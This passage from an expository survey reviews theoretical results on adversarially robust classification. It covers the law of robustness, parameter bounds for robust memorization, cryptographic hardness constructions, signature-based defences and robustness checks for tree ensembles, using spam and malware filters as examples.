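A classifier can be much smaller if it only has to be robust on a finite training set. Li and colleagues show that a network with about $nd$ nonzero weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, can classify $n$ training examples correctly under every attack with a budget below $s/2$.

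### The law of robustness

The product $nd$ also appears in a theorem about smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a function $f$ with $p$ trained parameters that fits $n$ examples with $d$ features each. The labels $y_i$ lie between $-1$ and 1 and contain noise. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label once the input is fixed, which is the squared error that even the best predictor makes on new inputs. The law of robustness is that, with high probability,

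$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\eta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

for every $f$ in the class at once. Here $\eta$ is the amount by which the fit beats the noise level, $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_2$ norm, and the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has $n=50{,}000$ training images with $d=3{,}072$ values each. Since $nd$ is about 154 million, a fit whose Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with the data needs roughly 150 million parameters. A network with 11 million parameters has a Lipschitz constant larger by a factor of $\sqrt{153.6/11}\approx3.7$. If a classifier $f$ outputs 1 for a malicious input and the threshold is 0, an attacker needs an $\ell_2$ change of at least $1/\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ to evade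 it. The smaller network can therefore guarantee resistance only to changes about 3.7 times smaller.

The proof counts functions and assumes isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional distributions. If the inputs have typical length 1, isoperimetry means that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ rarely differs from its average by much more than $L/\sqrt d$. Suppose the labels are 1 or $-1$, chosen by coin toss. To match them, $f$ has to be far from its average on many of the inputs, and the chance of this is about $e^{-d/L^2}$ per input and $e^{-nd/L^2}$ for all $n$. A class of $M$ functions is therefore unlikely to contain a good fit unless $\log M$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. With $p$ parameters of limited size and precision, $\log M$ is roughly proportional to $p$, and solving for $L$ gives the law. Without the limit on size, a single real parameter could encode a whole list of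 functions.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law is nearly the best possible. Their construction places a smooth bump at each training input, with a height equal to its label. On typical data the bumps don't overlap at the training inputs, so their sum fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with $n$ or $d$. The result is close to a nearest-neighbour classifier and stores the inputs and labels, which takes $n(d+1)$ numbers. To save memory, the designer can first project the inputs onto $p/n$ dimensions. With 11 million parameters that leaves 220 dimensions and again raises the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 3.7.

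The law applies to a small deployed model however it was trained, even if it was made by pruning or distilling a large robust network, because the small network is still one of a limited number of functions. Bubeck and Sellke show that if pruning leaves $q$ nonzero weights out of $p$, then $q\log p$ replaces $p$ in the bound, so starting from a larger network improves the bound only by a logarithmic factor. A weight reused in many places, as in a convolutional network, counts once, so the law limits memory more directly than it limits the number of operations.

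### Why 150 million is only indicative

The constants are a problem for anyone who wants to take the figure literally. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves a version with every constant explicit, though he hasn't tried to make them as good as possible. His lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is

$$\frac{\eta}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,Q}},$$

where $c$ describes the distribution of the inputs and is about 1 in the standard cases, and $Q$ is the number of parameters times a logarithm that is at least 3.8. Since $\eta$ can't exceed 1, the bound in the CIFAR-10 example is below 0.01 for a network with 11 million parameters. It exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters. The law therefore describes how the required size grows with $n$ and $d$, and its proof doesn't show that 11 million parameters are too few.

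Counting bits instead of parameters also weakens the bound. A model file of $K$ bits can hold at most $2^K$ different functions, so $0.69K$ can replace the parameter count in the proof. At 32 bits per weight, 11 million weights take 352 million bits, so $0.69K$ is about 243 million. This is more than $nd$, so the factor of 3.7 disappears. At 8 bits per weight, the factor is about 1.6. The bound also depends on the number of classes. Peter extends the law to functions with several outputs. With ten outputs, the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, unless the label noise is independent of the input.

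The law also applies only when the labels are noisy and the model has fitted them too closely. Bubeck and Sellke explain that without noise a small, smooth function might fit the data perfectly, so no general lower bound could hold. In a malware data set, noise would come from files that analysts mislabelled or whose features don't show whether they are malicious, and a filter gains nothing from memorizing those labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model, and they cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter that support early stopping.

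Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian inputs and for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere or a cube. The law also covers mixtures of a limited number of such distributions, which better describe data that fall into families. Peter weakens the assumption enough to admit distributions with heavier tails, but then $Q$ can't exceed $61n$. For 50,000 examples this means fewer than about 800,000 parameters, so the extension doesn't cover the network with 11 million. Peter also recounts that Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) proved a version for any distribution on a bounded region, of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. This bound lacks the factor $d$, so 50,000 parameters would be enough to bring it down to a constant. The increase from 50,000 parameters to 150 million therefore depends entirely on the isoperimetry assumption, which researchers would have to check on their own data.

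Even if isoperimetry holds, $d$ may not be the number of features. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still applies when $d$ is replaced by an effective dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary. They quote an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If the effective dimension in the CIFAR-10 example were also 40, $nd$ would fall to 2 million, and 11 million parameters would be more than enough. They add that data confined to a small region may behave as if the dimension were larger.

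"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares its law with published tests on 60,000 handwritten digits, where robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to about 3 million. If the digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts between 1 and 10 million parameters. The paper calls this comparison "highly speculative", partly because the tests measured robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks on new images, while the law concerns $\ell_2$ smoothness and the fit to training labels. Still, the prediction is closer to the test results than the old rule of one parameter per example, which would give about 60,000.

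A large Lipschitz constant also shows only that the function is steep somewhere, possibly far from any input an attacker could produce. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. Peter reports that von Berg and colleagues (2026) have a counterpart result for classifiers that replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance to the decision boundary. This distance grows in proportion to $p/(n\sqrt d)$.

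Having enough parameters does not by itself make a model robust. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, which train only the last layer of a network. These models remain fragile by Bombari and colleagues' measure of sensitivity, however many parameters they have.

### How the requirement grows with the attack

The law of robustness doesn't include an attack budget. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) ask how many parameters a ReLU network needs for robust memorization, which means classifying $n$ training examples correctly under every $\ell_2$ attack of a given size. Their answer depends on the robustness ratio $\rho$, the attack budget divided by half the distance between the two closest examples with different labels. At $\rho=1$, the regions that the attacker can reach from those two examples touch, so no continuous function can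 succeed.

The table applies their formulas to $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| Ratio $\rho$ | Parameters needed for the worst data set | Parameters that suffice for every data set |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.00000007 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.001 | 3,300 | 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 50 million |
| 0.5 | 2.4 million | 30 billion |

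In the first row, robustness requires no extra parameters. Kim and colleagues prove this for ratios up to $1/(5n\sqrt d)$, which is about 7 in 100 million here. Such an attack is far too weak to matter in practice. If the nearest pair of examples with different labels were 10 units apart on the 0–255 pixel scale, the attacker could move an example by less than a millionth of a unit.

The small number in the first row also depends on very precise weights. Ordinary memorization takes about $\sqrt n\approx220$ parameters, besides the 3,072 that read the input. Fifty thousand arbitrary labels contain 50,000 bits, so storing them all in those 220 parameters would take more than 200 bits per parameter. A phone that stores weights in 8 bits can't use this construction as it stands.

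For ratios between the one in the first row and about 0.0036, the construction may also fail on an arbitrarily small share of the altered inputs around each example. These failures would be harmless if the changes were random, but an attacker searches for them. Kim and colleagues can remove the failures by adding neurons that switch abruptly between two values.

At higher ratios, the number of neurons in the first layer matters. The proof uses $d+1$ examples. One is the origin, where every feature is 0, and each of the others has a single feature equal to 1. The origin has one label and the others have the opposite label. The closest examples with different labels are a distance of 1 apart, so the attack budget is $\rho/2$.

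A first layer with $m$ neurons computes $m$ weighted sums of the inputs. If $m$ is less than $d$, the input can change in some directions without affecting any of these sums. Suppose one of the $d$ examples is less than $\rho$ away from such a direction. An attacker can then move that example and the origin by less than $\rho/2$ each so that both produce the same sums. Later layers receive the same values for both points, so the network classifies them identically and gets one wrong. The squared distances from the $d$ examples to the set of these directions add up to $m$, so at least one is $m/d$ or less. The network can therefore be robust only if $\rho\le\sqrt{m/d}$, or $m\ge\rho^2d$.

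At a ratio of 0.5 with 3,072 features, the first layer therefore needs at least 768 neurons, a quarter of the number of features, which gives it at least about 2.4 million weights. A linear classifier is equivalent to a single neuron, so on this data set it can't be robust at ratios above $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.018. It can reach any lower ratio by checking whether the sum of the features exceeds ½. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks with ratios above ½, Kim and colleagues show that the worst data set requires 3,072 neurons, one per feature.

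The data set is again an extreme case, because every feature is equally important and each example has evidence on only one of them. If malicious files tend to have many suspicious features at once, a linear classifier has more evidence to add up and can withstand a larger attack.

The last row of the table also depends on whether zero weights are counted. Kim and colleagues count them and get 30 billion weights. Li and colleagues count only nonzero weights and, for ratios just below 0.5, get a number on the order of $nd$, about 150 million, times a logarithmic factor. The second figure would matter to a designer whose hardware skips zeros.

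*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) shows that a network can robustly memorize $n$ examples with a width, the number of neurons in its widest layer, that grows only with $\log n$. This is consistent with the need for 768 neurons, because when $n$ is large and the width is much smaller than $d$, the guarantee covers only small attacks. For $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$, a width of 28 is enough for a ratio $\rho$ of about 0.001, at which the minimum of $\rho^2d$ neurons is less than one. The paper also shows that the width must grow with $n$ to maintain the same robustness. If the width stays fixed, the largest attack that the network is guaranteed to withstand on every data set shrinks as a power of $n$.

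The narrow network is also impractical, because its depth is on the order of the number of examples times the width. In this example, each decision would have to pass through millions of layers in sequence, which is far too slow for a filter that has to answer while someone waits.

### From training examples to new inputs

Robust memorization and the law of robustness both concern training examples, but a filter has to classify inputs it hasn't seen. Bubeck and Sellke describe how robustness on training examples relates to robustness on unseen inputs as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) establishes a connection for the squared loss.

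Their argument starts from a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and average training loss $R$. An attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the training loss under attack is at most $(\sqrt R+L\varepsilon)^2$. On new inputs the loss is at least the noise level $\sigma^2$, with or without an attack. The robust loss on new inputs therefore exceeds the robust training loss by at least

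$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt R+L\varepsilon\big)^2 .$$

If the noise level is 0.04, the training loss is zero, and $L\varepsilon$ is 0.1, this gap is at least 0.03. With no attack, it is at least 0.04, so the bound reflects how closely the model has fitted the noise.

A small gap would require a class of functions too limited to fit noise. More and colleagues combine these facts to conclude that $L$ must grow at least in proportion to $n^{1/d}$. For 50,000 examples and 3,072 features, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, so the bound hardly restricts the model. They get a second bound by considering only functions with a small loss. This one does depend on the attack budget, but it applies only if $n^{-1/d}$ is small, and here it is 0.996. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, which More and colleagues say would enter only with an additional assumption such as isoperimetry. Their work therefore doesn't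 show that a filter needs at least 150 million parameters to be robust on new inputs.

The exponential bound of Li and colleagues applies to new inputs only when the data nearly fill a huge grid or a curved surface. This bound and those for training sets leave designers without a general formula for the size of the smallest robust malware filter. But the proofs do give a reason to test a somewhat larger model before blaming the training method for low robust accuracy.

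### When training has to leave the class

Training can also fail to find a small robust classifier when one exists. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that this can happen even in a very simple class that contains a perfectly robust classifier. A learning procedure is proper if it always outputs a member of the class, and improper otherwise.

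In a spam-filtering version of their construction, there are 300 spam templates, each of which a spammer can reword in a great many ways. Every filter in the class catches all 300 templates as written, but for 100 of them it misses one particular rewording. The class contains a filter for every choice of 100 templates, and no two filters miss the same rewording. Its VC dimension is 1, the same as that of the class of all thresholds on a single number.

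Spammers use only 200 of the templates, all equally often. One filter in the class has all its gaps in the 100 unused templates, so it is perfectly robust. But a training set of 100 messages contains at most 100 templates, and the data don't show which of the remaining 200 or more the spammers use. Whichever filter the training procedure picks, on average at least 50 of its gaps will be in templates that spammers use. Spammers who know the filter can then get at least a quarter of their messages through.

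More messages would help in this example, but Montasser and colleagues combine such constructions for every sample size into a single class that still has a VC dimension of 1. For that class, no fixed number of examples guarantees that a proper procedure succeeds on every distribution.

The problem is easy to solve with a classifier from outside the class. A majority vote of any three of the filters never fails, because only one filter misses any given rewording. Montasser and colleagues show that an improper procedure that uses voting can robustly learn every class with a finite VC dimension, although it may need a number of examples exponential in that dimension. In the spam example, the deployed filter takes three times the computation of a single member, and other classes may need more voters.

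If the device has room for only one member of the class, distilling the vote into a single filter won't restore the guarantee. Training a vote and then copying it into one member is still proper learning, so with the same 100 messages it also lets through at least a quarter of the spam on average. The designer needs more information about which inputs occur in use. In the spam example, unlabelled messages would be enough, because they show which templates are active.

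When the attacker's budget is measured in a norm, a linear classifier that is robust on its training data will be about as robust on new inputs from the same source, given enough examples for the number of features. The classifier still detects a malicious input after any attack within the budget $\varepsilon$ exactly when the input's original score is at least $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. This condition is itself a linear rule with a different bias, so the standard theory of linear classifiers applies. For another simple class, such as short lists of rules, a designer would have to establish separately that robustness carries over to new inputs, or measure robust accuracy on inputs held back from training.

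## When no fast classifier can be robust

A classifier with few parameters can still be slow, so lower bounds on the number of parameters don't determine how much time a robust classifier needs for each decision. Researchers have used hard problems from cryptography to construct classification tasks for which they can prove that every fast classifier is easy to evade, even though a slower, robust one exists. These tasks are very different from detecting spam or malware.

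In these proofs, an algorithm is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. By this generous standard, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps for $n$ bits is fast, even though a phone would need years to run it on an input of a million bits.

### Too little data or too little computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why attackers can evade all known classifiers:

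- No robust classifier exists.
- A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
- A modest amount of data is enough to identify it, but the search takes too much computation.
- Researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet.

They doubt that data is the main obstacle. If a designer knows that one of $N$ candidate classifiers is robust, the number of examples needed to pick a good one grows only with $\log N$. With $2^{1000}$ candidates and a robust error of at most 1%, their formula gives about 70,000 examples, ignoring a constant. But the obvious way to use those examples is to test every candidate, and no computer could test that many.

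The number of candidates can also be so large that even its logarithm is very large. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs such a case, in which a learner needs exponentially many examples to do better than chance.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn construct a task with secret directions to show that computation can be the obstacle to robustness. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers. In most directions, malicious and legitimate inputs follow the same bell curve. In the few secret directions, malicious inputs cluster around certain values and legitimate inputs cluster in the gaps between them. Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify an input by computing one weighted sum for each direction and checking whether most of the sums are closer to the malicious values or the legitimate ones. This classifier is fast and withstands small $\ell_2$ attacks.

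The directions are hard to find because the clusters are arranged so that the average value, the average square, the average cube and many further averages are the same for both classes. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn consider algorithms that learn through statistical queries. These are questions about averages, such as what share of malicious files have both feature 7 and feature 12, and each answer is correct to within a stated error. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent (the standard way to train neural networks) can all work this way. On this task, any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are extremely precise.

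The construction then adds one feature that is 0 for legitimate inputs and slightly above 0 for malicious ones. Ordinary training quickly finds a linear classifier that uses this feature and has perfect accuracy on unmodified inputs. An attacker can erase the feature with a tiny change, and the classifier then has to rely on the hidden directions.

The proof relies on no unproven assumptions, but it doesn't cover algorithms that use individual examples, such as nearest neighbour. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn believe the task is hard for these algorithms too. The obstacle is in training, because a phone could easily run the robust classifier if someone supplied the directions.

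### A robust classifier that takes too long to run

Later that year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* that the list omitted the case where the designer knows a robust classifier but it takes too long to compute.

Their example uses a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can tell from a random one. Suppose it turns 100 bits into 200, malicious inputs are its outputs, and legitimate inputs are random strings. The generator has at most $2^{100}$ outputs among the $2^{200}$ possible strings. A classifier that flags every string within 10 bits of an output catches every malicious input, even after an attack changes up to 10 bits. It is also robust on legitimate inputs, since changing 10 bits can get a random string flagged only if the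 string was within 20 bits of an output, and only about one in 700 is. But the obvious way to run this classifier is to try all $2^{100}$ seeds, and by the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no fast algorithm can tell malicious inputs from legitimate ones much better than by guessing.

Fast classifiers fail on that task even without an attack. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) construct a task where a fast classifier is perfect until someone attacks it. They start with a function $g$ that assigns one bit to every string $x$, chosen so that no fast algorithm can predict $g(x)$ better than guessing. They also use an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits have changed.

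Each input consists of a label bit, the encoding of $x$, and a bit $c$. In a legitimate input, the label bit is 0 and $c=g(x)$. In a malicious input, the label bit is 1 and $c$ is the opposite of $g(x)$.

Without an attack, a fast classifier is always right because it can read the label bit. The attacker sets that bit to 0, so the classifier has to work out whether $c$ equals $g(x)$. A slow classifier can do this by decoding the message, even if the attacker has changed an eighth of the encoded bits, and then computing $g(x)$. No fast classifier can, because anyone who had one could use it to predict $g$. They would pick $c$ at random, encode it with $x$, put a 0 in front and check whether the classifier labels the result legitimate.

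The proof needs no cryptographic assumption, since a function chosen at random is hard enough with constant probability. However, whoever generates the data must be able to compute $g$. Degwekar and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming that one-way permutations exist, which rearrange the set of strings and are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The data source picks a random string, applies the permutation and includes one bit of information about the original string that is hard to work out from the result. Labelled examples are then easy to produce, but attacked examples are still hard to classify.

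The construction without cryptographic assumptions also works for much tighter time limits. Suppose a server can compute some function in one second, while a phone limited to ten milliseconds can't predict it better than by guessing. Then there is a task on which the server can be robust and the phone can't, provided both limits leave time for the code. The phone loses all its accuracy when the attacker changes a single bit.

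### Fast to run but hard to learn

If a fast robust classifier exists but is hard to learn, allowing more time per decision doesn't solve the problem. Degwekar and colleagues construct such a task by replacing $g$ with a pseudorandom function, which is fast to compute with a secret key and looks random to anyone without it. Anyone with the key can run a fast classifier that withstands changes to an eighth of the encoded bits, but no fast training procedure can learn such a classifier from examples. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These are called one-way functions, and their existence is a minimal assumption in cryptography.

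Bubeck, Lee and colleagues had already proposed a task of this kind, based on a pseudorandom generator with a trapdoor, a secret that lets its holder recognize the generator's outputs. Their proof relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption, a standard assumption in number theory. Degwekar and colleagues point out that the known fast classifier for this task undoes an attack by trying every combination of changed bits, so it is fast only if the number of changes is fixed. Five changes to 1,000 bits allow about eight trillion combinations. Adding an error-correcting code to the construction fixes this problem.

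In another of their tasks, whether a fast classifier can be robust may depend on how many bits the attacker can change. The legitimate inputs are codewords of a random linear code, and the malicious inputs are codewords with every bit flipped. Solving a system of linear equations separates them easily. An attacker who flips some bits at random turns this into the problem of learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe is hard. If the attacker can change about $\sqrt m$ of an input's $m$ bits, the code's designer can build in a trapdoor that gives a fast robust classifier, but training can't find it. If the attacker can change a tenth of the bits, Degwekar and colleagues assume that no trapdoor is enough, so only slow classifiers are robust.

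| Task | Is there a fast robust classifier? | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions | Yes, but training by statistical queries takes too long to find it | Nothing unproven |
| Pseudorandom strings | No | Pseudorandom generators exist |
| Encoded hard function | No | Nothing unproven |
| Encoded one-way permutation | No | One-way permutations exist |
| Encoded secret-key function | Yes, but fast training can't find it | One-way functions exist |
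| Noisy codewords, about $\sqrt m$ changes | Yes, but fast training can't find it | Learning parity with noise is hard |
| Noisy codewords, $m/10$ changes | No | The same problem is hard even after unlimited study of the code |

### When the attacker's time is limited too

Attackers also have limited time, so a successful alteration does no harm if it would take a billion years to find. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) use this limit to protect a classifier that would otherwise be easy to evade.

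They rely on digital signatures. A signer creates a private key and a public key, and uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but no fast algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message without the private key.

Suppose that a filter reads eight bits and flags an input if at least four of them are 1. The malicious input 10110100 has exactly four, so an attacker can evade the filter by changing one bit. Garg and colleagues' construction adds these steps:

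1. The data source creates a new pair of keys, signs 10110100 and discards the private key. Say that the signature is 0110 and the public key is 1010.
2. The source attaches the signature and the public key to the input, repeating each bit of the key 11 times as a simple error-correcting code. The input now has 56 bits.
3. The filter recovers the key by a majority vote in each group of 11 bits and checks the signature. If the check fails, the filter rejects the input. Otherwise it counts the 1s in the first eight bits as before.

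Suppose the attacker can change up to five of the 56 bits. Changing the message to 10010100 gets it below the threshold, but the signature no longer matches, so the filter rejects it. Changing only the signature leaves the message as it was, so the filter can't give it the wrong label. The attacker could sign any message after replacing the public key with their own, but this takes at least six changes, because a majority of the copies of at least one bit have to flip.

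The attacker's remaining option is to forge a signature for 10010100, which takes one change to the message and at most four to the signature, so a successful attack exists within the budget. Finding a four-bit signature takes at most 16 guesses, but trying every 256-bit signature would take about $10^{77}$.

Garg and colleagues prove that a fast attacker can't make the protected classifier wrong noticeably more often than it is on unaltered inputs, while an attacker with unlimited time succeeds about as often as before. The device only has to do one extra check, of a kind phones already do whenever they connect to a secure website. Some classifiers, such as one that reads traffic signs for a car, can't reject an input. For these, they construct a different task, on which a classifier is almost always right against fast attackers but no better than a coin toss against attackers with unlimited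 time.

Signatures protect against changes made after an honest source has signed an input, such as edits to an image on its way from a camera. They help much less against spam, because the spammer writes the whole message and can sign a reworded version with a new key. The proof rules this out by counting changes to the key against the attack budget, but a spammer has no reason to keep the old key.

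Limiting the attacker's time doesn't always help, either. Garg and colleagues cite a proof by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that if the features are independent, a fast attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only a small share of the features. Garg and colleagues say it is still an open question whether an image classifier could be robust to fast attackers but not to unlimited ones.

### Whether natural tasks are this hard

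None of these proofs shows that a natural task, such as detecting malware or recognizing objects in photographs, has a robust classifier but no fast robust one. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn say the most important open question for their thesis is whether natural data is hard in this way, and note that researchers don't agree on what distribution describes natural images. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under a cryptographic assumption that for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. They concede that these models may behave in contrived ways.

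Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to expect natural tasks to be easier. They prove that if a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn in their sense, then one-way functions exist. The attacked inputs from one class must be very different from those of the other, because a robust classifier can tell the two collections apart. But no fast learning algorithm can distinguish them, and a known theorem turns any such pair into a one-way function. Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result, because either someone can find a robust classifier quickly or cryptographers get a new tool. They would be very surprised if sorting photographs led to new cryptography, so they suggest that for natural tasks, robust classifiers can be learned efficiently if they exist.

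This argument rests on plausibility, and it has gaps. The theorem requires a single fast attack that works against every fast classifier, whereas real attackers can adapt to the classifier they are attacking. Degwekar and colleagues don't know whether their conclusion holds for adaptive attackers. The argument is also less persuasive for malware than for photographs, because programs can contain encryption. Even if a natural task has a robust polynomial-time classifier, that classifier may be far too slow for a phone.

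*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) proves that fast robust classifiers exist for one idealized kind of data, inputs that follow a standard Gaussian distribution, when attacks are measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. The paper measures how easy a classifier is to evade by a number $K$ such that, for every distance $r$, at most a fraction $Kr$ of inputs are within $r$ of the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, $K$ is at most about 0.8. The paper's algorithm learns a classifier whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best classifier with a given $K$. The fraction of inputs within a chosen distance $r$ of the learned classifier's boundary is at most a constant times $Kr$. For fixed $K$ and $\varepsilon$, the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

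The tasks built from error-correcting codes don't contradict this, since their inputs are isolated strings and not Gaussian. The inputs in the hidden-directions task match a Gaussian on many averages, but they aren't Gaussian either.

Lange and colleagues have not found a classifier that a phone could run. When $Kr$ is no larger than about $\varepsilon$, training takes roughly $d^{K^2/\varepsilon^2}$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. With $d=100$ features, $K=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $100^{100}$, or $10^{200}$, steps. The classifier would use a polynomial of degree about 100, which can have around $10^{59}$ terms.

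## Models kept simple so that robustness can be proved

Limiting what a classifier can compute may also help its designer, because robustness is much easier to prove for some simple models than for larger ones. For linear classifiers, the designer needs only the dual norm of the weights. Some researchers have restricted other kinds of models so that an exact check, or at least a safe bound, takes little time.

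### Why tree ensembles are hard to check

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label or a score. An ensemble combines many trees by adding their scores or taking a majority vote. Trees suit small devices because a tree of depth six needs at most six comparisons per decision.

The robustness of a single tree is easy to check because each leaf corresponds to a box, meaning a range of values for every feature. The designer only has to measure how far the input is from each box with the wrong label. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that this can be done for every $\ell_p$ norm in time proportional to the number of leaves times the number of features.

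*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that the problem is NP-complete for ensembles. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and an algorithm for one could be used to solve them all. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of setting true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is three conditions joined by "or". If there are three clauses, for example, the ensemble has one tree per clause, which gives a score of 1 if the clause holds and $-3$ if it doesn't. The total is 3 when all the clauses hold and at most $-1$ otherwise. Finding any input with a positive score therefore means solving the 3-SAT problem, even if the attacker has an unlimited budget.

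This is a worst-case result. Kantchelian and colleagues also wrote the search for the smallest successful attack as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They found the running times acceptable for common models, but the time can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble. Of the models they compared on handwritten digits, tree ensembles were the easiest to evade.

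### One threshold per tree

A decision stump is a tree with a single threshold. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, show how to find the worst $\ell_\infty$ attack on a sum of $T$ stumps in a time of order $T\log T$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker move each feature by $\varepsilon$ whatever happens to the others, and each stump uses only one feature. The search therefore splits into a separate small problem for each feature:

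$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g(x+\delta)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\ \min_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon} g_k(x_k+\delta_k),$$

where $g_k$ is the total score from the stumps that use feature $k$. Since $g_k$ changes only at thresholds, it is enough to try one value in each interval between them.

Suppose a malicious file has a value of 0.5 for some feature, and $\varepsilon=0.2$. One stump gives 2 if the value is at least 0.4 and $-1$ if it is lower. Another gives $-1.5$ if the value is at least 0.6 and 0.5 if it is lower. Together they give 2.5 before the attack, $-0.5$ if the attacker lowers the value below 0.4, and 0.5 if the attacker raises it to 0.6 or more. The stumps on all other features add up to at least 1 under any attack, so the total can't fall below 0.5 and the file will always be flagged.

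A cruder method adds up the worst score of each stump separately. Here that gives $-1-1.5+1=-1.5$, but no input can reach this score, because no value is both below 0.4 and above 0.6, so the bound proves nothing. Andriushchenko and Hein use this kind of bound for deeper trees, where the exact answer is hard to compute, and train the trees to do well on it. On eight two-class data sets, the bound overstated the robust error of the trees trained this way by at most half a percentage point.

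On handwritten 2s and 6s, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, ordinary stumps had an error rate of 1.7% without an attack and 99.9% under the worst one. Training against the exact worst case changed these rates to 3.0% and 9.2%. Trees of depth four, trained on the bound, had rates of 0.7% and 3.8%. They also had a lower robust error than the stumps on seven of the eight data sets, so choosing stumps only for the exact check would usually have reduced robust accuracy.

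Andriushchenko and Hein could also see how training had made the trees robust. Robust training had put almost all the thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, whereas ordinary training had put thresholds very close to 0 or 1. More than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves a pixel across a threshold in the robust trees. This has the same effect as the rounding that defeats the attack in Nakkiran's example.

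The difficulty of checking robustness depends on the norm that limits the attacker. If the attacker can change a fixed number of features by any amount, Wang and colleagues compute the largest drop in the score that each feature can cause and add up the largest of these. Under an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ limit, all the features share one allowance, and moving a feature across a threshold uses up part of it. Choosing which thresholds to cross is then a knapsack problem, like packing the most valuable items within a weight limit, and checking even stumps becomes NP-complete. Wang and colleagues round the amount each crossing uses, which gives a fast check that never certifies a vulnerable input but sometimes fails to certify a robust one. The binary features of many malware filters need none of this, because a stump on a binary feature is a linear function of that feature, so a sum of such stumps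 is a linear classifier.

### Keeping thresholds apart

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) allows deeper trees but restricts their thresholds. The trees decide by majority vote, and the ensemble must be "large-spread", meaning that any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

In their example, three trees compare the same feature with 10, 12 and 17. The feature's value is 11, and the attacker can change it by up to 2. Lowering it to 9 flips the first tree's vote and raising it to 13 flips the second's, but no value flips both. Someone who checked the trees separately would count two lost votes out of three and wrongly conclude that the attack succeeds. The thresholds 12 and 17 can't cause this error, because no value is within 2 of both. In a large-spread ensemble, the attacker can cross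 a feature's thresholds in only one tree, so attacks on different trees use different features and never conflict.

The check then takes three steps:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that leads to a leaf with the wrong label.
2. Count the trees for which this change is within the budget. If they are a minority, the input is certified.
3. Otherwise, take the cheapest changes that together flip a majority and combine their sizes. The input is certified only if the combined size exceeds the budget.

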